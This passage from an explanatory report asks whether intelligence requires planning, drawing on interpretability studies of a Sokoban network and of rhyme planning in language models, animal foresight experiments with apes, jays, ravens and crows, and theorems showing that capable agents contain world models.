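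They then watched the network extend several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, it began with an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, giving the network 15 extra rounds of calculation, the routes became more accurate. The network could also solve more puzzles with the extra time, so it passes Ginsberg's test of improving with thought. During training, the benefit of extra time appeared at about the same time as the inner routes.

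The most important test was to alter the routes represented inside the network. The researchers designed puzzles with a short and a long path to the solution, where the network normally took the short one. They then added patterns from the probes to its internal activity, marking the squares on the short path as ones it would never use and pointing it towards the start of the long path. If the represented routes were only a by-product, this should have had little systematic effect on the network's moves.

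When the researchers altered one of the network's three layers, the network walked the player the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed boxes the long way in 56% to 81%, depending on the layer. When they added random patterns of similar strength instead, it took the long way in 28% to 34% of attempts for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes. The random results varied a lot between runs, especially for walking, but the difference is large enough that the network very likely acts on its inner routes.

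The evidence that the network compares alternatives is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which the network drops one route for another. Still, those examples fit the definition of planning, and it is hard to think of a reactive rule that would explain them as well as the effects of extra time and of altering the routes.

The Sokoban result supports the practical claim fairly well, at least where mistakes are permanent. The network got rewards only for solving puzzles, and it learned to plan because planning helped. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say that nobody knows whether such networks can learn to plan in general. The result also weakens the case for treating planning as a sign of intelligence, because the Sokoban network plans but is as narrow as Deep Blue, and few people would call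 either intelligent.

### Do language models plan their rhymes?

Language models are a more interesting case because they can handle many subjects. They produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, which might suggest that they don't plan beyond the next word. Researchers can check this with rhyming couplets. After writing a line that ends in "night", a poet will often think of "light" before starting the second line, and choose the other words to lead up to it. A poet who doesn't plan ahead can write most of the second line before looking for a rhyme.

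In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku thinks ahead when writing rhyming couplets. They found possible rhyme words in the model's inner activity before it began the second line, and when they suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line ending in another. Three studies from 2026 looked for the same ability in models that anyone can download, and reached somewhat different conclusions.

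*What's the plan?* (2026) is the most positive about planning in language models. It separates forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that word influences the words leading up to it. For instance, a model that represents "elephant" in advance should write "an" rather than "a" before it. The researchers could change both the final word and the words before it by adding a signal to the models' internal activity. They tested 23 models, some quite small, and concluded that implicit planning is widespread.

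*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports only half of this in the Qwen-3 family of models. The researchers found internal features associated with particular rhyme sounds. At the end of the first line, they made the features for a new sound seven times as strong as usual. The larger models then tended to end the second line with the new rhyme, but the words in between didn't lead up to it any better than before. These models therefore seemed to plan forward but not backward.

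*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) is the most sceptical study, and tested three families of models in more than ten sizes. Like the Sokoban researchers, Ma and Rui used probes, and found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. They then copied inner activity from one couplet into another to find out which information the models used to choose the rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. The others kept using the last word of the first line until they reached the rhyme, although a probe could find the rhyme at the line break in those models too.

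The contrast is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. A model can write a good couplet by looking back at "night" when it needs a rhyme, which is a response to a past input. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Making a signal seven times stronger shows that a model can use it, while copying activity from another couplet comes closer to showing what the model normally uses.

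Even Gemma's behaviour may not be planning. Preparing for one particular rhyme is anticipation. To plan, the model would have to compare where different rhymes would lead, and Ma and Rui don't test whether it does. So a language model could be the counterexample we are looking for, an agent with very wide abilities that does no planning between one word and the next.

Language models can plan in writing. Asked to choose between a ferry and a long detour, a model can write out both options, estimate the arrival time for each, and base its answer on what it has written. This is planning even if the model produces each word by simply reacting to the words before it, just as a person who works out a long sum on paper has still done the sum. To use such a model as a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires planning, someone would have to stop it from writing out its options and show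 that it still copes with as many different situations.

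## How do experiments test whether animals plan?

Researchers have to infer planning from an animal's behaviour because the animal can't describe its thoughts. In many experiments, they try to refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that only humans can act for a need they don't feel at the time. If this is right, a well-fed jay can't provide for tomorrow's hunger except by instinct. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain why researchers treat acting for a future need as a test of foresight. An animal that could imagine tomorrow's hunger as if living through it should feel some of the urge that comes with it, and that urge could affect what it does today.

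A test that requires an animal to act for a need it does not yet feel is a test of mental time travel more than of planning. A hungry rat that compares two rooms before turning is planning, even though it already feels the need for food.

Endel Tulving, who had asked K.C. about tomorrow, proposed a more practical test called the spoon test. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) describes it. In an Estonian children's story, a girl dreams of a party with chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because the guests had to bring their own spoons. The next evening she goes to bed holding a spoon. To pass the test, a subject must likewise get an object now that will be useful only later and somewhere else.

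Suddendorf and Corballis proposed several safeguards for tests of planning. Using a single trial prevents rewards from teaching the animal the right answer. Using a new problem rules out an answer that the animal has inherited or practised. If the animal has to choose at a different time and place from where the problem arises, the sight of the problem can't prompt the choice. If the animal doesn't need the reward when it chooses, current hunger can't explain the choice. None of the experiments below has all four safeguards.

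### Apes that carry tools

Mulcahy and Call (2006) gave a version of the test to bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use*. The apes first learned, over at least 11 trials, to use a tube to get food from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and put out a selection of tools, a quarter of which would work. After five minutes they sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later they let the ape return, and it could get the food if it had taken a suitable tool with it and brought it back.

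In the first experiment, three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 trials each, and Scarf and colleagues list every result. The best ape, an orangutan called Dokana, succeeded 15 times and the worst twice. The average success rate was 44%. Scarf and colleagues estimate that an ape choosing blindly would succeed about 13% of the time, assuming it would pick a suitable tool one time in four and bring it back half the time. By their calculation, three of the six apes clearly did better than that.

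The apes improved only slightly over the sixteen trials, from 19 successes in the first eight to 23 in the last eight. Three of the six succeeded on their first trial, which would happen by luck only about 3% of the time if the chance level is right. So learning from rewards during the test doesn't fully explain their success. But the apes had already earned food with the tube during training, and may have come to value it for that reason.

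In this experiment the apes could also see the apparatus while they chose. Mulcahy and Call later used a hook in place of the tube and hid the apparatus during the choice, and the apes still succeeded. In another experiment the researchers extended the delay to 14 hours.

As a control, they gave four new apes a reward for bringing back the hook, without letting them use it on anything. If the earlier apes had merely learned that returning with a tool earns food, the new ones should have done just as well. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that two of them never brought the tool back and the other two seldom did. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, objects that this was harder to learn, because the apes got no food for using the hook and had to connect the reward with picking it up much earlier. The objection is fair, but these apes had had the same training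 with the hook. If its learned value was enough to make an ape carry it, they should have carried it more often, at least at first.

Results from other primates are very mixed. Two chimpanzees and an orangutan saved a plastic hose for sucking up fruit soup in 79% to 86% of trials. In a separate study, seven of ten chimpanzees never brought back the right tool, and six macaques failed all 17 of their trials. Scarf and colleagues think the macaques' failure counts against an explanation based on learned associations, because monkeys are good at learning them. This is weak evidence, since species and individuals may also differ in how readily they carry things.

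### Jays that expect no breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested eight western scrub-jays, birds that store food in the wild. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the procedure. In the evenings the jays ate powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. They had no food overnight, and in the morning the researchers put each bird in one of two rooms for two hours. One room always had breakfast and the other never did. After each bird had spent three mornings in each room, the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds whole pine nuts one evening, with trays of sand in both rooms to bury them in. The birds stored an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, according to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review.

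The jays had never stored food in these rooms before, so they could not have learned where to put it from earlier rewards. A bird that simply preferred places where it had eaten would have stored food in the breakfast room.

However, the jays might have learned to associate one room with hunger, and hunger might have made them store food there. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore served breakfast in both rooms, peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that usually lacked it.

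The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation, now known as compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store each kind of food in places where they haven't found it before. This would protect them from a thief that raids only one kind, and they could do it without anticipating the next day's breakfast. In both of Raby's experiments, a bird with this tendency would store food in the same places as a bird that plans.

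Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, designed an experiment in which a bird that plans and a bird that compensates for past shortages should store food in different places. Suppose a jay visits rooms A, B and C in turn, one a day, and finds food every other day, starting on the first. In room A, it finds food on day 1, nothing on day 4 and food on day 7. If the pattern continues, it will find nothing there on day 10, so a planner should store food in room A. But a bird that compensates should prefer room B, which had food on only one of three visits.

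Six Eurasian jays took this test, and six took a version with two kinds of food. Neither planning nor compensatory caching explained their choices well. In the version described here, the jays' choices best fitted an equal spread across the rooms. Amodio and colleagues gave this pattern a 72% probability among the possibilities they compared, against 16% for compensatory caching and 0.2% for planning.

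This result is weaker evidence against planning than it appears from the numbers. To do well, a bird had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day one after only nine 15-minute visits, and a person who failed to work that out might still plan well. But the result isn't evidence for planning either, and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, notes that Raby's result did not replicate in another species, the Canada jay.

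Other experiments address the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis more directly. Researchers fed jays one food until the birds lost interest in it, but the jays still stored that food if they were going to lack it later. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) calls this clear evidence against the hypothesis, but acknowledges that critics dispute it and that some of the work has failed to replicate. The jays also stored and recovered food several times, so when they first recovered it, they could have remembered what they had stored and learned that storing it was rewarding. Raby's design avoids this problem because the birds stored food only once, but Shettleworth's explanation could still apply. In 2023 Johanni Brea and colleagues published a learning model of food-storing birds, and a version that could not imagine the future was enough to explain the results of 28 experiments.

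### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Critics could say that the jays were using a special talent for storing food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore chose two tasks that ravens don't face in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one, they learned to open a box of food by dropping in a stone. In the other, they learned to trade a bottle cap, the token, with a person for food. They also handled other objects and learned that these were useless.

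Before the first test, each raven saw the box or the person but had no stone or token. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray with one useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person came back 15 minutes after that.

The ravens picked a token 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged 78% of those tokens. They picked and used the stone in 79% of trials, and one bird scored lower because she found a way to open the box without it. After a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token.

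Next, the experimenters added a small piece of food to the tray. Taking it meant giving up the chance of something better. The ravens chose the stone or token in about 73% of trials and the food in the rest. In a control without a useful object, they always took the food.

Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* reported an objection from the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Alex Taylor, who later developed it with Suddendorf in a published critique. The ravens might have learned to link the stone and the token with excellent food. They would then pick these objects because they liked them, as a person might pick up a coin without having anything to buy.

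One of Kabadayi and Osvath's two replies to this kind of objection was that the ravens chose correctly from the start. In all eight first trials across the two tasks, the birds chose the useful object, and in six they went on to use it. This shows that they didn't learn the choice during the test, but they could have learned it during training, which included 35 exchanges with the token.

The other reply came from an experiment without the delay. The birds chose the object over the small food every time, up from 73% with the delay. If the object had only a fixed value of its own, removing the delay should have made no difference. But an object's learned value could rise when food follows sooner. That can't explain the birds' choices on the first trial without a delay, when they had not yet experienced the quicker reward. There were only seven such trials, though, and all seven choices would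 be correct about 12% of the time even if the birds were still choosing the useful object at the old rate. The birds had also just walked past the box or the person, which may have acted as a cue.

Osvath had acknowledged the same problem in earlier work with apes. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, Osvath and Persson (2013) found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save a token and exchange it later, but wrote that the apes might have picked the token because they had so often got food for it.

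### How learned value can look like planning

Lind tested the objection by programming a simulated animal that only learns values and running it through the ape and raven experiments. The animal has two kinds of memory. One, v, stores the value of doing something in a given situation, such as taking a token when it sees one. The other, w, stores the learned value of an object or situation in itself. For example, if a trainer clicks a clicker each time she feeds a rabbit, the click becomes a reward, and the rabbit will work for the click alone. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement.

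Both memories follow the same kind of rule as the rat in the maze, without a discount for delay:

change in v = α × (u + w of what came next − v)

change in w = α × (u + w of what came next − w)

Here u is inborn value, which food has and a bottle cap doesn't. Lind set the learning rate, α, at 0.2 and the value of the good food at 6, and started every v at 1. The arithmetic below uses these settings, starts every w at 0, and omits the small penalty Lind gave each action.

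1. In its first exchange, a simulated raven takes the token, meets the person, hands the token over and eats. The person's w rises from 0 to 1.2, because food came next. The v for taking the token falls from 1 to 0.8, because what came next was the person, who was still worth nothing.
2. In the second exchange, taking the token leads to a person worth 1.2. The v for taking it rises to 0.88, and the token gets a w of its own, 0.24.
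3. With each further exchange, more of the food's value passes back to the token. After 35 exchanges, the v for taking it is 5.98.
4. Meanwhile, five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects lower the v for taking one of them from 1 to 0.33.

The animal then chooses at random, but favours higher values, with the probability of each option proportional to e^v, where e is about 2.718. With one token and three useless objects on the tray, it takes the token 99% of the time on the first trial. For the stone, which the ravens had as few as eight trials to learn about, the same calculation gives 85%. The real ravens chose the token in 99% of cases and the stone in 89%.

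So a bird can do well on its first trial without predicting that the person will come back, because it already learned to value the token when it got food in training.

Lind's full simulation followed the experiments trial by trial, with 500 simulated animals in each. The simulated apes did worse than the ravens, as in the real experiments, because they had less training and no chance to learn which objects were useless. The ravens did best without a delay, because food then followed each time they took the object. The tool kept most of its value for the simulated apes, because they still got food with it after each delay. This answers Osvath's argument that if the apes were relying on associations, the tool should lose its value because they couldn't use it straight away.

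When Lind removed conditioned reinforcement (w), the model failed. Taking a stone never brings food directly, so the simulated animal didn't learn to take it and increasingly preferred the small piece of food. The experiments therefore rule out the simplest kind of reward learning, in which only food itself reinforces behaviour.

The simulation doesn't fit the data perfectly. In the token task, the simulated ravens almost never took the small food, but the real ones took it in 15 of 56 trials. Delay seems to have affected the real ravens more than the simulated ones, and adding a discount for later rewards to the model might fix this. The simulation was least accurate for the control with the four new apes, who carried the hook less often than predicted. Lind concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning as a complete explanation of these studies, which seems right, since the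 model doesn't show that ravens choose this way.

In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018), the experimenters, Osvath and Kabadayi, answered Redshaw and his co-authors. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures "outside one's current sensory scope", in areas for which the animal has no special predisposition. Lind points out that his simulated animal meets this definition. Under this report's definition, it doesn't plan, for the same reason that a rat with model-free learning doesn't. So their disagreement with Lind is partly about the word "planning". The remaining question is whether ravens would still take the stone if they had reason to think the box wasn't coming back.

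### Children with keys

Scarf and colleagues argue that we should judge apes by the same standards as children, and describe an experiment by Suddendorf and colleagues with three- and four-year-olds. Each child saw a box with a triangular or cross-shaped keyhole, and twice used the matching key to get a sticker. The experimenter then secretly swapped the key for a broken one and showed that it no longer worked. After 15 minutes of games in another room, the child could choose one of four keys to take back. Of the four-year-olds, 65% chose correctly. Only 29% of the three-year-olds did, close to the 25% expected by chance.

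The children had a single trial, whereas apes usually get 14 or 16. But children can be told they are going back to the first room, while an ape has to learn this from experience. The delay also came before the choice, so the children had to remember the problem but did not have to keep the key for an hour.

The children had twice got stickers with the right shape of key, so learned value is a possible explanation here too. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites a later study that supports this explanation. Children saw a problem and then chose between two objects they valued, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose no better than chance, although they could remember the problem. Some four-year-olds may therefore pass the usual test by picking the only object that has been useful to them. This also weakens Kabadayi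 and Osvath's claim that ravens outperform four-year-olds, because the ravens had far more practice with the useful objects.

### Crows with three useful tools

Boeckle's team included both believers and sceptics about animal planning, among them Suddendorf and Taylor, and registered its method in advance. The team trained New Caledonian crows to use three tools, each with its own apparatus: a stick to get meat out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to work a food dispenser. All three tools had brought the crows food, so a general liking for tools wouldn't help them choose the right one.

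The crows then trained on a routine with the tube. They saw the baited tube for a minute, chose from a tray in the next compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that. The tray held the three tools, a ball, and a piece of apple, which the crows liked less than meat. In some training trials, the tube contained only apple and the tray offered meat, so it was best to choose the meat over the stick. Four of the nine crows passed the training.

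In the test, the crows went through the same routine, but with the platform and the dispenser in alternating trials. Guessing would give about 2 correct choices out of 10. One crow got 9, two got 7 and one got 3. Crows choosing by past reward should have taken the stick, which had earned them the most food in this routine. The three crows that scored 7 or more still did better than chance when the team assumed they had learned to ignore the ball and the apple, leaving three options.

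This is better evidence of planning than the raven experiment, because the right tool depended on which apparatus the bird had seen. But association could also explain the result. Each crow had previously used the stone with the platform and the hook with the dispenser, so it might have remembered seeing the platform and picked the stone because it associated the two. In the terms used here, that would be anticipation from a remembered cue. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely, given the delays and the new combination of routine and apparatus, but accept they can't completely rule it out.

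### What would a stronger experiment change?

Both Redshaw and Boeckle's team suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the animal before it chooses. Suppose a crow sees a platform baited with meat, watches somebody smash it, and then has to choose between a stone and a piece of apple. A crow that plans should take the apple, because the stone can no longer get it the meat. A crow that values the stone because it has brought meat before will still take it, and so will one that links stones with platforms. An agent with a successor representation would probably take the stone as well, since it hasn't yet learned that the stone no longer leads to meat.

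The noise might make a crow avoid stones, so each bird should also have a trial in which the experimenter smashes the tube and leaves the platform intact. In that trial, a crow that plans should take the stone. The experimenters would also need to check beforehand that the crows want the apple when no tool is useful, because no crow chose it in the original test.

Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, as in the devaluation test with rats. With crows, this would mean ending each trial as soon as the bird had chosen.

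Because each crow gets only two trials, the number of crows matters a great deal. A crow that chose at random would get both trials right one time in four. If four crows all got both right, luck would be a poor explanation, since the chance of that is 1 in 256. But if one of them failed, as one did in the original test, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be about 5%, so the researchers would need to train more birds.

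## What can behaviour reveal about an agent's model of the world?

When a crow picks the right tool, experimenters can change the test to find out whether it was following a remembered cue. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a look-up machine that is meant to be a case where no change to the test would help. The machine holds a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only a limited number of sentences in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. The machine then finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

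Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'. A chess player could fool people similarly by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other. Block claimed only that looking up what somebody else has already thought of isn't intelligence. An intelligent machine didn't have to work as people do, and Block would call Martians with very different inner processes intelligent.

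Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that what someone believes depends on how their brain turns inputs into outputs, whatever happens in between. On this view, if a computer running a vast Excel workbook replaced a person's brain and controlled the body exactly as before, it would share that person's beliefs. This matters less for planning, because a machine that only looks up its responses doesn't plan, even if Pelczar is right about its beliefs.

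Block estimated, using figures he admitted were arbitrary, that the list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This supports Coelho Mollo's reply that such a machine is physically impossible. Block had already argued that a definition must hold in every conceivable case, so even a physically impossible machine can refute one. The two positions are compatible because Block was attacking a definition, while Coelho Mollo is defending a practical test, which a contrived exception need not refute.

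But Block also pointed out that people misread things, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a much smaller lookup table and a few tricks. The table for a laboratory task with two buttons can be very small.

### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists often use the two-step task to find out whether people plan. We can picture it as two buttons and two rooms. The left button usually leads to the red room and the right button to the blue room, but on 30% of turns the chosen button leads to the other room. In either room, the player makes a second choice and may get a reward. The chances of a reward change gradually over time.

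Suppose the left button unexpectedly leads to the blue room, where the player finds a reward. A player who has only learned which button led to a reward will tend to press left again, while a player who plans will tend to press right, because that button usually leads to the blue room.

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated several kinds of agent on this task and on a simplified version. In the simplified version, each button leads to its usual room 80% of the time and there is no second choice. One room gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time. Two habits produced the same pattern of choices as the planner.

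An agent with the first habit treats the last turn's room and result as part of the present situation. It presses right after a reward in the blue room and left after no reward there, and does the opposite for the red room. These rules form a four-line table that the agent can fill in by model-free learning. An agent with the second habit keeps a running estimate of which room currently gives more reward and presses a fixed button for each case. It earned about as much reward as a planning agent did. Neither agent predicts where a button will lead before pressing it.

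The first habit is fairly easy to detect in a long record of choices because it depends only on the last turn, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier turns. The second is harder to detect. Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from planning only by fitting a mathematical model of each strategy to the whole record and comparing the fits. That works in a simulation, where the true strategy is one of the candidates, but a real rat might be using a habit that nobody has thought of.

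Animals also have little reason to plan in the original task. In the simulations of Akam and colleagues, a planner got a reward on 55.7% of turns and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning doesn't improve performance in this task. Planning does help in the simplified version, where the planner got a reward on 64.9% of turns and the model-free agent on 59.4%, but the habits that imitate planning work well there too.

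*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a newer version that occasionally swaps the buttons' usual destinations. A reward in the blue room then no longer indicates which button to press, so both habits fail. An agent with an even richer habit could in principle still succeed by tracking which room is better and which button currently leads where, with a fixed response to each of the four combinations. But because it tracks where the buttons lead, that agent has a world model, even if it never compares outcomes. The new version therefore requires information about the consequences of actions, but not necessarily planning.

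### From choices to probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a wide class of environments. Each environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states are fixed. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities.

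Two numbers describe the agent:

- The goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals that a goal asks for in sequence. "Go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has a depth of 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can.
- The failure rate, d, limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. If a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 achieves it at least 72% of the time.

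The theorem applies to agents that meet this standard for every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small number of these goals, all of them either-or goals.

Suppose that each time a robot presses a lift's button, the lift goes upstairs with probability P = 0.3 and otherwise goes to the basement. A tester who doesn't know P asks the robot to either wave or beep before its next ten rides. If it waves, it succeeds if the lift goes upstairs on at most k of those rides. If it beeps, it succeeds if the lift goes upstairs on more than k. The robot can't influence the lift, so it does best by choosing the option more likely to succeed.

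| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Beep |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Wave |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Wave |

The tester asks about each k in turn. A robot that always chooses correctly switches from beeping to waving at k = 3, so the tester estimates P as 3/10 without watching any rides.

The tester's estimate is less precise when the robot is less capable. With d = 0.5, the robot may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it can either wave or beep when k is 2 or 3. Its first wave may come when k is 2, 3 or 4, so the tester's estimate may be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

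For any P, n and d, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each ride adds two sub-goals, pressing the button and then arriving in the right place, and the wave or beep adds one more, so 25 rides give a depth of 51. If P is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. Halving this bound takes about four times as many rides. With a failure rate of 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as a perfect one, but its choices still give the same bound at a depth of 451.

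The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lift went upstairs only 1% of the time, the limit at depth 51 would be about 0.021, roughly twice that probability. A robot that thought the lift never went upstairs would still give the best answer to all the tester's questions about 25 rides. This is a serious gap in a test of foresight because some of the events most worth preparing for are rare.

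Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the depth to 600 only reduced the error for the least experienced agents to 0.155, presumably because they knew little about the environment. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked well on average.

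However, these agents planned with explicit world models. The experiment shows that a tester can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. Richens and colleagues rely on the proof for that claim.

### What a myopic agent's choices leave open

A second theorem concerns myopic agents, which are optimal for every goal they must reach at the very next step but need not be good at longer ones. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices don't narrow down any single probability, so each could still be anything from 0 to 1.

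Suppose a commuter wants to be at work at the next step and can take a bridge or a ferry. An optimal myopic commuter needs to know only which is more likely to get them there. In a world where every action has the same chances of leading to each place, any pattern of choices is optimal, whether the chance of getting to work is 0, 0.5 or 1. Whatever the commuter does, an observer can't rule out such a world, which proves that the observer can't put a limit on that chance.

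But the observer can still learn something about how the probabilities compare. If an optimal commuter takes the bridge, the bridge must be at least as likely as the ferry to lead to work. That rules out a world where the bridge works 20% of the time and the ferry 90%, although either probability could still have any value on its own. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can "even partially determine" the probabilities from a myopic agent's choices. This is true of each probability alone but too strong for the two together, because an observer can tell from the choices which action is best for each immediate goal.

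The theorem also assumes that the observer knows only the agent's choices. An observer who already knew that the ferry succeeds 80% of the time could infer from the commuter's choice that the bridge succeeds at least 80% of the time.

The theorem also does not show that myopic agents lack a world model. A commuter who knew every probability exactly but cared only about the next step could make the same choices as one who had only learned that the bridge is better, so an observer could not distinguish the two by their behaviour.

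This is a good reason to test agents on more than immediate results. If every goal ends at the next step, an agent can score perfectly with just a list of the best action for each goal. Slightly longer goals don't help much, because a goal with a single lift ride can reveal at most whether P is above or below a half. The robot needs a fairly accurate idea of P to keep choosing well only when goals involve many rides.

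The goals have to be long, but the tester may not need to watch each attempt for long, because the robot's first action, a wave or a beep, already contains the information. A score based only on what the robot achieves at that moment would miss it, since neither waving nor beeping achieves anything in itself. But the tester needs some reason to believe that the robot is good at such goals, and the obvious way to find out is to watch some attempts to the end.

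### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances and that it can see the true state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent chooses partly at random, the tester must measure how often it waves and how often it beeps. The failure rate must also be below 0.5, because a robot that chooses by tossing a coin can succeed at least half as often as a perfect robot even though its choices reveal nothing about the lift. The chances of the two options add up to 1, so the coin-tossing robot succeeds half the time. Below 0.5 the method works, but less precisely than for an agent that doesn't choose at random. With 25 rides, P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the guaranteed error rises from 0.105 to about 0.19.

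Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. The original question about 25 rides covers every possible order of results, about 34 million in all. A simpler question is whether the robot would rather try to get upstairs once or to end up in the basement seven times running. If P is 0.2, seven basements running have a probability of 0.21, so that is the better option. Eight have a probability of only 0.17, so the single attempt to get upstairs is better. If an optimal robot switches between seven and eight, the tester can work out that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203.

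The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The tester describes goals in terms of the true states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. The goals also have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually visit the lift as often as required. It needs to know about the lift only when it first chooses whether to wave or beep.

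Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same wouldn't need to know anything about the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. And the theorem doesn't explain how an agent that can't tell upstairs from the basement would have learned how often the lift goes there. The extension to hidden states is probably of little relevance to animals, which have limited time and pursue what they can detect. The extension to random choices is more useful, because animals don't always make the same choice in the same situation.

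### A model is not a plan

All these theorems assume that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the agent can always get back to where it was. Sokoban doesn't meet the second condition, because one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. A squirrel facing winter doesn't meet it either, because it can die of starvation. The theorems therefore don't cover some of the cases where looking ahead seems most valuable.

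The either-or goals are also rather like quiz questions about probabilities, so it's not very surprising that an agent must contain the answers to do well on them. Richens and colleagues expect that success at other sets of simple tasks would imply a world model too, but they haven't shown this for ordinary skills such as getting to work or storing food, some of which may need much less.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices contain a world model. They acknowledge that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan, which is the most important limit of their result for the question of planning. Suppose somebody worked out the best action for every goal up to depth 51, in every situation the lift robot might meet, and stored the answers in a table. A robot that used the table would meet the theorem's conditions, so a tester could recover a fairly accurate model of the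 lift from its choices, even though the robot would only be looking up entries, as Block's machine does. Behaviour can therefore be good evidence of what information an agent contains without showing how it chooses.

In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) cite the theorem in support of a demanding idea of agency, in which an agent builds a world model and uses it to compare possible actions. The theorem supports the claim that the agent has a world model, but not that it uses the model to compare actions. Adlam and colleagues also argue, much as Ginsberg did, that no realistic agent could rely on a table, so it must encode general relationships, such as that rain makes walking worse. But an agent could encode that relationship as a habit of taking the bus when the sky is dark, without comparing the bus journey with the walk.

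Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Designers may not need to build in a model, though, because training by trial and error may produce one, much as the Sokoban network developed inner routes that nobody had programmed. The theorem implies that if such training produces an agent competent at enough long goals, it will also have produced a world model.

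### Regulators and changed environments

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem shows far less than this title suggests. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby called this set of responses a model, but the response could be the same in every state. If a room stayed steadiest with the heating always on, a heater with its switch jammed on could count as a model of the room, although nobody could use the switch to predict anything about the room.

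Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes what causes what as well as what tends to happen next. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment.

Suppose the fire alarm and the sprinklers in a building always start at the same moment. An agent can learn to predict both from the smoke a moment earlier, which is enough to pursue any goal in the building as it stands. It doesn't need to know whether the alarm sets off the sprinklers or the sprinklers set off the alarm. But if an electrician disconnects the alarm, an agent that has to keep its papers dry does need to know, because the sprinklers will still come on unless the alarm was triggering them.

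## Does defining intelligence as prediction solve the problem?

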